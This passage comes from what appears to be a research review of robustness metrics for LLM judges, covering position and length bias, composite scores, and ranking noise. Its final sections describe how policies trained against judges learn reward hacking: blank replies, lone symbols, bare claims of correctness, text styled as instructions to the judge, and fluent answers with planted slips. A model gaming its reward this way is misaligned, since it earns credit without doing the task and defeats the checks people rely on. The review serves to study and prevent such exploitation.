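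As in the MT-Bench tests, a judge can pass a test that uses identical answers and still favour one of two similar ones. Qwen2.5-14B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical non-empty texts. On 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, it chose a winner in 99.2% of its verdicts. When the order was swapped, it picked the same answer both times on 27 of these pairs and the same position both times on 32.

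The failure rate also depends on the kind of duplicate. Llama-3.1-8B never preferred one of two identical answers when they contained ordinary text, but it always chose a winner when both were empty or made of blank spaces. Pooling these results gives a failure rate of 67%, which reflects how the model handles unusual inputs more than how it judges ordinary answers.

### Why a difference is harder to measure than a level

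Most robustness measures are differences between performance with and without a cue. A difference can be much less reliable than the two scores that produce it. Suppose a group of judges takes a test twice, once without the cue and once with it, and both sets of scores have a variance of 1. Let r be the mean reliability of the two sets and c their correlation across judges. If the errors are independent:

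variance of the difference = 2 − 2c

error variance of the difference = 2 − 2r

Subtracting the second from the first leaves a true variance of 2r − 2c, so:

reliability of the difference = (r − c) / (1 − c)

If two scores each have a reliability of 0.9 and they correlate at 0.8, the difference between them has a reliability of (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. Subtraction removes most of what the scores have in common, which is largely real ability, but keeps the errors from both.

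Judges' accuracy with the cue is likely to correlate highly with their accuracy without it, because an accurate judge usually remains fairly accurate when the cue is added. Suppose the true accuracy of a group of judges averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and their true losses from a cue have a standard deviation of 2 points. Each judge sees its own random sample of 200 items, and its verdicts flip about as often as judge S's. The standard error would then be about 2.8 points for accuracy and 2.4 points for the loss. Despite its smaller error, the loss has a reliability of only 0.41, compared with 0.93 for accuracy, because the judges differ so little in how much they lose. Raising the reliability of the loss to 0.8 would take about 1,100 items per judge.

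Psychologists have found the same problem in people. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) gave students several well-known cognitive tests twice, about three weeks apart. In the flanker task, participants report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it, and they respond more slowly when those arrows point the other way. In the first study, response times had a reliability of 0.74 when the arrows matched and 0.66 when they conflicted. The difference between the two response times had a reliability of only 0.40, although its measurement error was smaller, at 15 milliseconds compared with 24 and 32.

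In another task, participants looked at large letters made of smaller ones and responded faster to the large letters. The effect was strong and similar in size in both sessions, but its estimated reliability for ranking people was zero.

Hedge and colleagues explain that "reliable" has two meanings. Experimenters call an effect reliable if it appears in nearly everyone, and such an effect is easier to detect when people differ little. Researchers comparing individuals call a task reliable if it ranks people consistently, which requires people to differ. Low variation between people can therefore make a task's average effect dependable while making the task poor at ranking them.

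A perturbation test could have the same weakness. Lukassen and colleagues found that an emotional tone biased every typed decision model and every 2026 LLM judge they tested. This is good evidence that the flaw is common, but it doesn't show that the test can rank the judges. To check whether a ranking is reliable, a tester could randomly split the items in half and see whether the two halves give similar rankings.

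*Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned versions of these tasks that measured individual differences reliably in under 100 trials. The equivalent for judges might be to choose cues and cue strengths that affect some models much more than others. Even when reliability is low, a precise estimate for a single judge is worth keeping. If a judge loses 8 points with a narrow confidence interval, the loss is real even if every other judge loses about the same.

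### Comparing like with like

If one group of students does worse than another on an exam question, the question may be unfair, or the group may know less. Test designers separate these explanations by comparing students of equal ability from the two groups. If a gap remains, the question has differential item functioning.

Sachdeva and Boudol used a related method to test whether LLMs judge comments differently depending on the group they target. They fixed each comment's level of hatefulness at the value from human ratings, then estimated whether a model was stricter or more lenient for each target group. The effect was significant in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group. All nine models were more likely to find hatefulness in comments about Muslims than the human scale predicted. The method treats the human scale as fair, so a bias among the human raters could look like an opposite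 bias in the models.

The same idea helps to compare judges of unequal accuracy. A tester can match items by how often each judge gets them right without the cue, then compare the effect of the cue within each group. In the invented example, the fake citation changes accuracy as follows:

| Without the citation, the judge is | Judge S | Judge W |
|---|---:|---:|
| always right | 100% to 93% | 100% to 100% |
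| guessing | 50% to 0% | 50% to 0% |
| always wrong | 0% to 33% | 0% to 6% |

Judge S is more sensitive to the cue than judge W on items where the judge's verdict was firm, and the two are equally sensitive on items where they guess. Matching items by how sure each judge was therefore separates a judge's susceptibility to the cue from how often it is unsure. However, the matched items may still differ in other ways, such as topic, because the two judges find different items easy.

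Matching on a noisy measure can also create a false effect through regression to the mean. When Sunkavalli grouped the Brazilian essays by their human scores, the LLM judges marked the weakest fifth 62 points higher than the humans did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. The judges seemed to compress the scale, but errors in the human scores would produce the same pattern.

Sunkavalli checked this on four sets of English essays that two people had marked independently, using one person's scores to form the groups and the other's to measure the gap. The compression remained in two sets, disappeared in one and reversed in another. A tester who matches items by a judge's clean accuracy also needs one set of scores for matching and an independent set for measuring.

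## Does the choice of metric change which judge looks most robust?

For the two invented judges, it does. The table brings together the metrics for the fake citation and shows which judge each one favours.

| Metric | Judge S | Judge W | Favours |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Repeat flip rate | 4% | 9% | S |
| Flip rate (1 − consistency) | 12% | 11% | W |
| Excess flip rate | 8% | 2% | W |
| Accuracy lost, in points | 8 | 7 | W |
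| Accuracy lost, in log-odds | 0.68 | 0.28 | W |
| Accuracy lost, in Cohen's h | 0.23 | 0.14 | W |
| McNemar's statistic | 53 | 45 | W |
| Unconditional harmful flip rate | 10.0% | 9.0% | W |
| The same, corrected for noise | 8.0% | 4.5% | W |
| Conditional harmful flip rate | 11.1% | 15.8% | S |
| The same, corrected for noise | 8.9% | 7.9% | W |
| Firm correct verdicts overturned | 7.0% | 0.0% | W |
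| Strict robustness | 80% | 48% | S |
| Share of accuracy lost | 9% | 12% | S |
| Share of the lead over guessing lost | 20% | 100% | S |

Judge W looks more robust on ten metrics and judge S on five, but this count means little because several rows show the same fall in accuracy in different units. In four rows the judges are about one point apart, which is too small a difference to rank them with 1,000 items.

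The repeat flip rate doesn't involve the citation. The other four metrics that favour S depend on the judge's initial accuracy. Strict robustness counts only items the judge first got right, and the other three divide by the judge's correct verdicts or by its lead over guessing. W started with fewer correct verdicts, so it does worse on all four. The corrected conditional rate is the exception, because the correction halves W's rate.

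### Agreement with humans

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports enough figures to make a similar comparison for real judges. The researchers tested 21 judges from nine providers on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. They compared each judge's verdicts with the benchmarks' labels, and measured position and length bias on MT-Bench. For 17 of the judges, they also repeated the MT-Bench and JudgeBench items three to five times with the answers in both orders. The study collected about 541,000 verdicts, all at temperature zero.

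Its main measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the judge and the human agree, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If S, W and the answer key all pick each position half the time, p_e is 0.5. The citation then lowers S's kappa from 0.80 to 0.64, a fall of 20%, and W's from 0.14 to 0, a fall of 100%. These percentages match the last row of the table.

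On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human verdict 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one-third. But at that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Much of the gap probably comes from comparisons that the humans called a tie, which the percentages leave out and kappa seems to include. At the same chance rate, a kappa of 0.48 would correspond to agreement on about 65% of all comparisons.

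The choice between the two measures also affects the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 is sixth by percentage agreement and 13th by kappa.

### Opposite flips that cancel

Norman and colleagues report two measures of position bias. The aggregate measure is |P(A wins) − 0.5|, where P(A wins) is how often the judge picks the first answer when it sees every pair in both orders. The position flip rate, which appears in an appendix, is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order.

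The table shows both measures on MT-Bench for seven of the 17 judges, with their ranks among the 17 in brackets (1 is best). Repeat reliability is Krippendorff's alpha across repeated runs. Alpha is related to kappa and works for more than two sets of verdicts.

| Judge | Kappa | Repeat reliability | Aggregate position bias | Position flip rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.977 (3) | 0.038 (8) | 3.5% (1) |
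| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.958 (6) | 0.004 (1=) | 3.8% (2) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.916 (15) | 0.094 (15) | 8.8% (8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 (12) | 0.988 (2) | 0.125 (16) | 12.2% (12) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (14) | 0.888 (17) | 0.020 (6) | 18.1% (16) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (15) | 0.992 (1) | 0.192 (17) | 18.9% (17) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 (17) | 0.889 (16) | 0.013 (4) | 13.7% (15) |

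Qwen 3 8B is the most repeatable of the 17 judges and the most position-biased by either measure. Both it and Gemini 2.5 Flash have a repeat reliability above 0.95 and an aggregate bias above 0.10, a combination that Norman and colleagues call the "consistency–bias paradox". They explain that the two properties are compatible, since a biased verdict can be perfectly repeatable.

The aggregate measure and the flip rate rank judges differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.36 across the 17 judges. GPT-5.4-mini is the fifth least biased by the aggregate measure but 15th of 17 by flip rate, and it has the lowest kappa of all 21 judges. If there are no ties, the aggregate measure is half the net movement between positions, while the flip rate is the gross movement. GPT-5.4-mini would then have favoured one position on about 8% of pairs and the other on about 6%, so most of its flips cancelled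 out in the aggregate measure.

Some of the disagreement must have another cause. Without ties, the aggregate measure cannot exceed half the flip rate, but it does for nine of the 17 judges. The two measures may treat ties differently, or they may come from different sets of runs.

Correcting for noise changes the order again. The reliability figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini would change roughly 6% of its verdicts on a repeat run, compared with less than 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Subtracting these rates from the flip rates leaves about 7 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and 11 for Gemini, so GPT-5.4-mini looks more robust even though its uncorrected flip rate was higher.

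### Are accurate judges less position-biased?

The correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and position flip rate on LLMBar, mentioned earlier, comes from *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, which studied what happens when a benchmark's operators replace its judge. Its eight judges were four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2.

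The correlation is strong, but with only eight judges it is less precise than it looks. Even if the judges were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.78 to −0.99, and they are not independent because they come from only two model families, Qwen3 and MiniMax. A general difference between the families could produce much of the correlation. The result also comes from a single benchmark, and the paper describes it as an association, not a mechanism.

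In the figures from Norman and colleagues, whether judges with a higher kappa look more robust depends on the metric. These judges had lower position flip rates, with rank correlations of −0.83 on MT-Bench and −0.89 on JudgeBench. But on MT-Bench, the rank correlation between kappa and aggregate position bias was only −0.11. A researcher who used the aggregate measure would conclude that accuracy and position bias are almost unrelated.

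### Two ways to measure length bias

The same two studies also seem to disagree about length bias. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they recommend that testers stop emphasizing length bias under standard pairwise prompts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* instead added a fixed, harmless string of padding. Its measure of verbosity bias, for which it gives no formula, was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

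The studies' use of different judges doesn't explain the disagreement, since five of the 21 judges were also used in Soumik's padding test. The padded answers in that test were about 2.8 times as long as the originals.

| Judge | Correlation of length with verdict | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
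| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

Llama and Claude react to padding in opposite ways, but both have a correlation near zero.

A padding test changes the length of an answer and little else, so a change in the verdict is probably due to the padding. A correlation compares answers that differ in many ways, and length may be related to quality. Suppose a judge is biased towards length, so that it is right 80% of the time when the better answer is longer but only 60% when it is shorter. If the better answer is longer in only a quarter of the pairs, this judge will pick the longer answer half the time (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%) and show no overall preference for length.

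The opposite error is also possible. In Kishore's simulated ratings, longer requests tended to be better, so length had a correlation of 0.38 with the human scores, compared with 0.56 for the LLM scores. Only the excess over the human correlation suggests bias, so a raw correlation means little without a human baseline. By that standard, a correlation of zero could even indicate bias against long answers.

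*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges for image tasks, uses a measure that avoids some of these problems:

length bias = accuracy when the correct answer is longer − accuracy when it is shorter

For the judge in the example, this gives 20 points regardless of how often the better answer is longer. But it still compares different items, and the pairs where the better answer is longer may be easier.

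None of this fully explains why all 21 correlations are so close to zero, given how differently some of the judges react to padding. The calculation may be responsible. Each pair appeared in both orders, and if swapping the answers reversed the sign of the verdict but not of the length difference, the two halves would cancel out.

Padding tests are limited because they lengthen an answer with filler, which is worse than useful detail. Soumik also cut some answers short, and all five judges correctly preferred the longer, more complete version on 88% to 100% of pairs. Claude's slight preference for the shorter answer in the padding test therefore looks more like a penalty for filler than for length.

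### What a composite score does

Some researchers combine several metrics into one number. Weng and colleagues did this for their safety judges with the Policy Invariance Score:

score = max(0, 1 − 5 × [0.4 × E + 0.3 × (1 − R) + 0.3 × U])

E is the excess flip rate after rewrites that keep the policy's meaning, with negative values counted as zero. R is the share of flips in the expected direction when a lenient policy replaces a strict one. U is the share of all the judge's flips that occur on clear records after a meaning-preserving rewrite.

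The published scores run from 0.70 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash, which Weng and colleagues describe as more than a factor of 20. Two scoring choices produce much of that range. Gemini scores 0.03 if its unreadable replies count as flips and 0.41 if they are left out. The researchers also chose the multiplier of 5 so that the worst judge would score near zero. With a multiplier of 1, the published scores of 0.70 and 0.03 would be 0.94 and 0.81.

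| Judge | E | 1 − R | U | Published score | Score with a rate in place of U |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 0.8% | 18% | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31% | 0.54 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 0.0% | 31% | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 0.0% | 29% | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 0.0% | 43% | 0.28 | 0.87 |

Although E has the largest weight, U dominates the score because its values are much larger. U accounts for nearly 90% of GPT-5.4-mini's deduction and all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

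U is also a share of flips, so it doesn't measure how often a judge flips. If a judge flipped only once in the whole test, and that flip was on a clear record after a meaning-preserving rewrite, U would be 100% and the score would be zero. If it never flipped, U would be undefined. Extra flips can even raise the score. If a judge had ten flips, four of which counted towards U, then 30 more flips after rewrites that deliberately alter the policy would lower U from 40% to 10%. This would add 0.45 to the score, although the judge had become less stable. Weng and colleagues prove that the score falls whenever one of its three components gets worse, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because flipping more often can lower U.

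The mix of records also gave GPT-5.4-mini an advantage. Half of its labelled records were clear, compared with two-thirds for Haiku and DeepSeek. Evenly spread flips would produce 30% in a half-clear sample and 40% in a two-thirds-clear one, a difference of 0.15 in the final score.

The last column replaces U with each judge's excess flip rate on clear records, without changing the rest of the formula. Weng and colleagues publish this rate for four of the judges. DeepSeek's value rises from 0.28 to 0.87, almost equal to Haiku's, and Gemini's becomes the lowest of the four.

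Changing the weights matters less. The researchers tried 2,000 random sets of weights on their original four judges, and GPT-5.4-mini came first in almost every one. Adding GPT-5.6 Sol changes this only a little, since Sol would lead under about 13% of all possible weightings. With weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, for example, Sol moves into first place and Gemini drops to last. The researchers acknowledge that their weights reflect their own view of how serious each failure is, and they publish the components so that others can choose different weights.

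A single score can also hide components that rank judges in opposite orders. Li and colleagues found that the judges best at spotting invented facts tended to be the worst at noticing missing qualifications, with a rank correlation of −0.86 across seven judges. Averaging the two abilities would give similar scores to judges with very different weaknesses.

### Is it the metric, the benchmark or chance?

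A tester can be sure that the metric changed the order of the judges only if both metrics are calculated from the same verdicts. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives a clear example. Five judges compared answers in 4,000 battles from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Each judge also ranked the nine systems that wrote the answers, and the last column compares that ranking with the one from the users' votes.

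| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Three identical repeats | Kappa with voters | Rank correlation for systems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 86.8% | 0.202 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 84.5% | 0.217 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 100.0% | 0.302 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 94.2% | 0.266 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 80.7% | 0.052 | 0.17 |

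Opus is the most consistent judge when the answers swap places, but only fourth in agreement with the voters. Haiku is less consistent than Opus but agrees with the voters more. Both gaps between Opus and Haiku exceed three standard errors. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reverse order on style edits, but their gap in consistency could have been chance. The voters can be wrong, however, and Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness than casual users do.

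The last column is the least precise. With only nine systems, the difference between 0.89 and 0.67 comes from four of the 36 pairs of systems.

Even with the metric held fixed, changing the benchmark can change which judge looks more robust. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B had a lower position flip rate than MiniMax M2.7 on MT-Bench (7.7% versus 18.1%) but a higher one on JudgeBench (25.3% versus 15.6%). Both differences exceed three standard errors. Across all 17 judges, the flip rates on the two benchmarks have a rank correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.36 for the two measures of position bias on MT-Bench. The metric may therefore have changed the order more than the benchmark did, although 17 judges are too few to be sure.

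*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found similar differences in accuracy. On LLMBar, Qwen3's accuracy rose from 46.3% for the smallest model to 67.8% for the largest. On PandaLM, another set of pairwise comparisons, it fell from 77.9% to 76.9%. After correction for 18 tests between models adjacent in size, the only significant improvements were from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on two of the four datasets.

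Chance can explain some large changes in rank, especially when judges have similar scores. Norman and colleagues report that Llama fell from fifth place by kappa on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. But on MT-Bench, the 13 judges in fifth to 17th place have kappas between 0.430 and 0.465, each with a standard error of about 0.015, so Llama's fifth place is not very meaningful. Its low position on JudgeBench is better supported, because the kappas there range from 0.27 to 0.88.

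The Policy Invariance Score is even noisier because U depends on few flips. The published rates work out to about 55 flips for DeepSeek and 40 for Haiku. This gives each score a standard error of about 0.1, so the gap between 0.28 and 0.47 could be due to chance. When Weng and colleagues later collected new verdicts for the original policy, DeepSeek scored 0.48. With their second policy it scored 0.66, the highest of the four judges if Gemini's unreadable replies count as flips.

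A bootstrap can show how far to trust a ranking of judges. Han and Kim used the same resampled battles for every judge, which keeps items that are hard for all of them from inflating the apparent differences between judges. If one judge ranks above another in nearly every resample by one metric and below it in nearly every resample by a second, the choice of metric changed the order.

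## Do these metrics predict which flaws an optimiser will exploit?

Every metric so far is an average over a fixed set of items that a tester chose. When developers use a judge to select answers or train a model, the process favours answers that the judge overrates. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the model under training (the policy) writes answers, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

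Suppose a judge accepts 2% of ordinary wrong answers, but 90% of a rare kind that makes up one wrong answer in a thousand. On a representative test set, it accepts about 2.1% of wrong answers. If training then leads the policy to produce only the rare kind of wrong answer, the judge accepts 90% of them, although it hasn't changed.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied optimisation against a reward model, using both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. The researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. Optimising against a proxy almost always raised the proxy's score, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger proxies and more training data reduced this overoptimisation but did not eliminate it.

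### Why accepting wrong answers matters most

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts as correct. According to *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), false positives are more directly connected than false negatives to reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards without doing the task. Repeated rewards are enough to train the policy to exploit these errors, even without information about how the judge works.

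False negatives, or rejected correct answers, also do harm. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with a rule-based checker, which often rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. Adding an LLM judge to review the rejected answers raised the policy's average score on six benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. Unlike a false negative, which only withholds a reward, a false positive rewards an error that the policy can then repeat.

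A flip rate mixes the two kinds of error and misses the most dangerous false positives. If a judge accepts the same wrong answer every time, its flip rate on that answer is zero, but the policy can collect the reward on every attempt. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) contrasts such persistent errors with random ones, which average out over training. The conditional harmful flip rate also misses these false positives, because it excludes cases the judge initially got wrong.

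### Average and worst-case rates

A judge may accept one kind of wrong answer far more often than another, so a tester who tries several kinds has to decide how to combine the results. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges ten replies that contained no solution, such as a blank, a punctuation mark or an opening phrase with nothing after it. The judges could compare each reply with the correct answer. The table gives false-positive rates on a multi-subject benchmark.

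| Judge | Average of ten replies | Worst reply |
|---|---:|---:|
| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |

General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, has half the average rate of Qwen2.5-7B but a much higher worst-case rate, so a policy that found the worst-case input would gain more by exploiting it. The researchers first noticed the problem when a policy being trained with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge stopped solving problems and wrote only short opening phrases, which the judge kept rewarding.

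The measured worst case depends on how hard the tester searches. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such judges, cites an automated search that pushed the false-positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The review treats this as an upper bound, because more realistic additions to an answer succeeded at most 58% of the time. A worst-case rate also doesn't show whether a policy would ever produce the replies that cause the false positives.

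Huang and colleagues saw the effect of this gap when they fine-tuned a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to check maths answers. Fine-tuning improved its accuracy in static tests, but after about 450 training iterations, a policy learned to earn rewards from this judge with lone symbols or meaningless text, and the policy's real performance collapsed. The original model also had high false-positive rates, from 5% to 26% on six kinds of empty or misleading reply, but the policy trained with it did not exploit these errors. A third judge, xVerify-3B, accepted almost none of these replies, and its rewards stayed accurate throughout training. A high false-positive rate did not always lead to exploitation.

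### Predicting the first flaw

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it, so they multiply the two rates to get the pattern's exposure. On the scale of one training step:

exposure = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Propensity is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern. In one run, 2.13% of the policy's answers consisted of an assurance that the answer was correct, backed by a claim of authority, and the judge accepted 61% of such answers. With 256 answers per step, the exposure, or expected number of rewarded answers per step, was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, about 3.3. The judge accepted another pattern 90% of the time, but only 0.59% of the policy's answers followed it, so its exposure was about 1.4. The policy exploited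 the first pattern, despite its lower false-positive rate.

The study covers 14 kinds of degenerate answer, including empty symbols, random characters, bare claims of correctness and text made to look like instructions to the judge. Before training, the researchers measured how often each judge accepted an example of each kind on 471 maths problems.

Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never writes degenerate answers on its own (19 of 174,760 samples). The researchers therefore seeded the 14 patterns by fine-tuning it on its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by degenerate ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the training set, and these shares rotated across three versions of the policy. The policy's propensity to write a pattern could then vary while the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern stayed the same.

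The policy then trained for 300 steps with the judge as its only source of reward. Of the 36 main runs, 24 combined four judges, two levels of difficulty and the three seeded policies. Nine more tested three new judges, and three used unseeded policies. Each check measured the share of test answers that followed a given pattern, were wrong and fooled the judge. The pattern counted as exploited if this share rose by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row.

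The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. The table shows how often each predictor gave its highest score to the pattern that the policy exploited first.

| Predictor | Correct first pattern | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's static accuracy | – | 0.379 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The values here come from the 24 runs with the four original judges, which give 336 combinations of run and pattern. In nine of these, the policy exploited the pattern.

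The false-positive rate was right only half the time when choosing among the patterns that a judge accepts. Its AUROC is still almost as good as exposure's, but that comparison includes easier cases. Many of the 327 unexploited combinations are easy to rule out because the judge hardly ever accepts the pattern.

Static accuracy, measured on the policy's ordinary answers, is the same for every pattern in a run, so it cannot predict which one the policy will exploit. The researchers computed its AUROC by treating lower accuracy as a sign of danger, and the value of 0.379 means that this was wrong more often than right. Four judges are too few to conclude that accuracy is harmful, and the most accurate one, xVerify-0.5B, was the only one that no policy exploited.

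In the first 24 runs, which used the original judges, the lowest exposure of any exploited pattern was 1.92. Used as a threshold, this value correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with new judges. One new judge, Qwen3.6-35B, accepted one kind of empty reply on 85% of problems and almost nothing else. Its average over the 14 kinds would be about 6%, which hides the flaw, while its worst case of 85% would suggest a risk of exploitation with any policy. The researchers predicted no exploitation with the policy that had the lowest dose of that pattern, and none occurred.

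### Predictions recorded in advance

Lyu and colleagues recorded every exposure score before training. For ten additional runs, they also recorded which pattern the policy would exploit first and when.

Four of these runs repeated earlier ones with a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might do after finding a flaw. Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any. Blocking the pattern with the highest false-positive rate did not change which pattern the policy exploited first. Blocking the pattern that the policy had exploited delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, and the policy then exploited a different pattern.

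The other six runs used policies seeded with only two patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers chose the pairs so that exposure predicted one pattern would be exploited and either the false-positive rate or propensity predicted the other. Exposure predicted the correct pattern in all six runs. Exploitation also began within the predicted period each time, though earlier than the central estimate.

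### Why hard prompts matter

The main runs include 12 pairs that differ only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, the policy exploited a flaw on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The judges accepted 14.7% of degenerate answers on both sets, so testing the judges alone would not have revealed the difference.

The likely explanation is the training method, GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same problem. Here it used groups of eight. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers in a group, each accepted answer gets this advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces it:

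advantage = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems, which gave an accepted answer an advantage of about 1.9. They accepted nearly two-thirds of the answers to easy problems, which gave an advantage of about 0.7. A degenerate answer that the judge wrongly accepts on a hard problem is often one of the few in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforces it more strongly. The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the difference.

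The comparison within groups also explains the one wrong prediction among the four runs with a blocked pattern. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, only slightly more often than it accepted the starting policy's answers overall (26%), so the pattern never spread.

### Later takeovers and small policies

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only the first flaw the policy exploits. In six runs, the policy later exploited a second pattern, and each time the judge accepted the second more often than the first. Once most answers follow the first pattern, the average reward in a group approaches the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern. Only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can then earn an above-average reward. Worst-case rates may therefore matter more as training continues, but only for patterns that the policy still produces. In one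 run, the pattern with the higher rate had disappeared from the policy's answers and never took over.

The study's main weakness is the seeding. Without it, even a judge that accepted every degenerate answer would have given an exposure below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern a policy exploited first. None of the three unseeded runs led to exploitation. The results therefore show which of several planted habits grows first, but show little about how such habits arise. The study also used only one small policy on maths problems with whole-number answers, and its detectors recognise only the 14 known patterns. The 12 correct predictions in the main runs are not fully independent, because those runs began from just three seeded policies.

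### Exploitation by ordinary mistakes

A policy can also exploit a judge with answers that look normal. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on school maths problems against judges that did not see the correct answer. The policies learned to write fluent solutions with a wrong setup or an arithmetic slip. The table shows how the false-positive rate changed for four judges of the smaller, 0.5-billion-parameter policy.

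| Judge | Before training | Steps 101–150 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% |

The mix of wrong answers changed while the judges stayed the same. OLMo and Llama started at nearly the same rate, but OLMo ended 13 points higher.

Wang found that judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be exploited less. Wang measured the depth of exploitation as the rise in the judge's false-positive rate divided by the most it could have risen. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUROC before training. The 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14, and it is probably too narrow because the combinations share judges and policies.

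Wang also looked for a better predictor and selected one of eight candidates. On the first eight combinations, its rank correlation with depth was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUROC. In a blind test on three new judges, it ordered two of the three pairs correctly, while AUROC got all three right. The test was inconclusive, because a random ranking of three judges is correct one time in six, but the new predictor no longer outperformed AUROC.

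### Choosing the best of four

Best-of-N selection applies less pressure than training, and a judge can fail at it without having any particular flaw to exploit. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with a set of reference scores. Landesberg then calculated how much of the possible gain GPT-5 would capture if it chose the best answer to each prompt:

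recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice)

GPT-5's recovery was only 21.0%. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random choice.

One reason is that most of the variation was between prompts. Some prompts got poor answers from every model, and a judge can raise its overall correlation by scoring all of those answers low. But choosing an answer requires information about which answer to the same prompt is better. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores, the correlation fell to 0.27.

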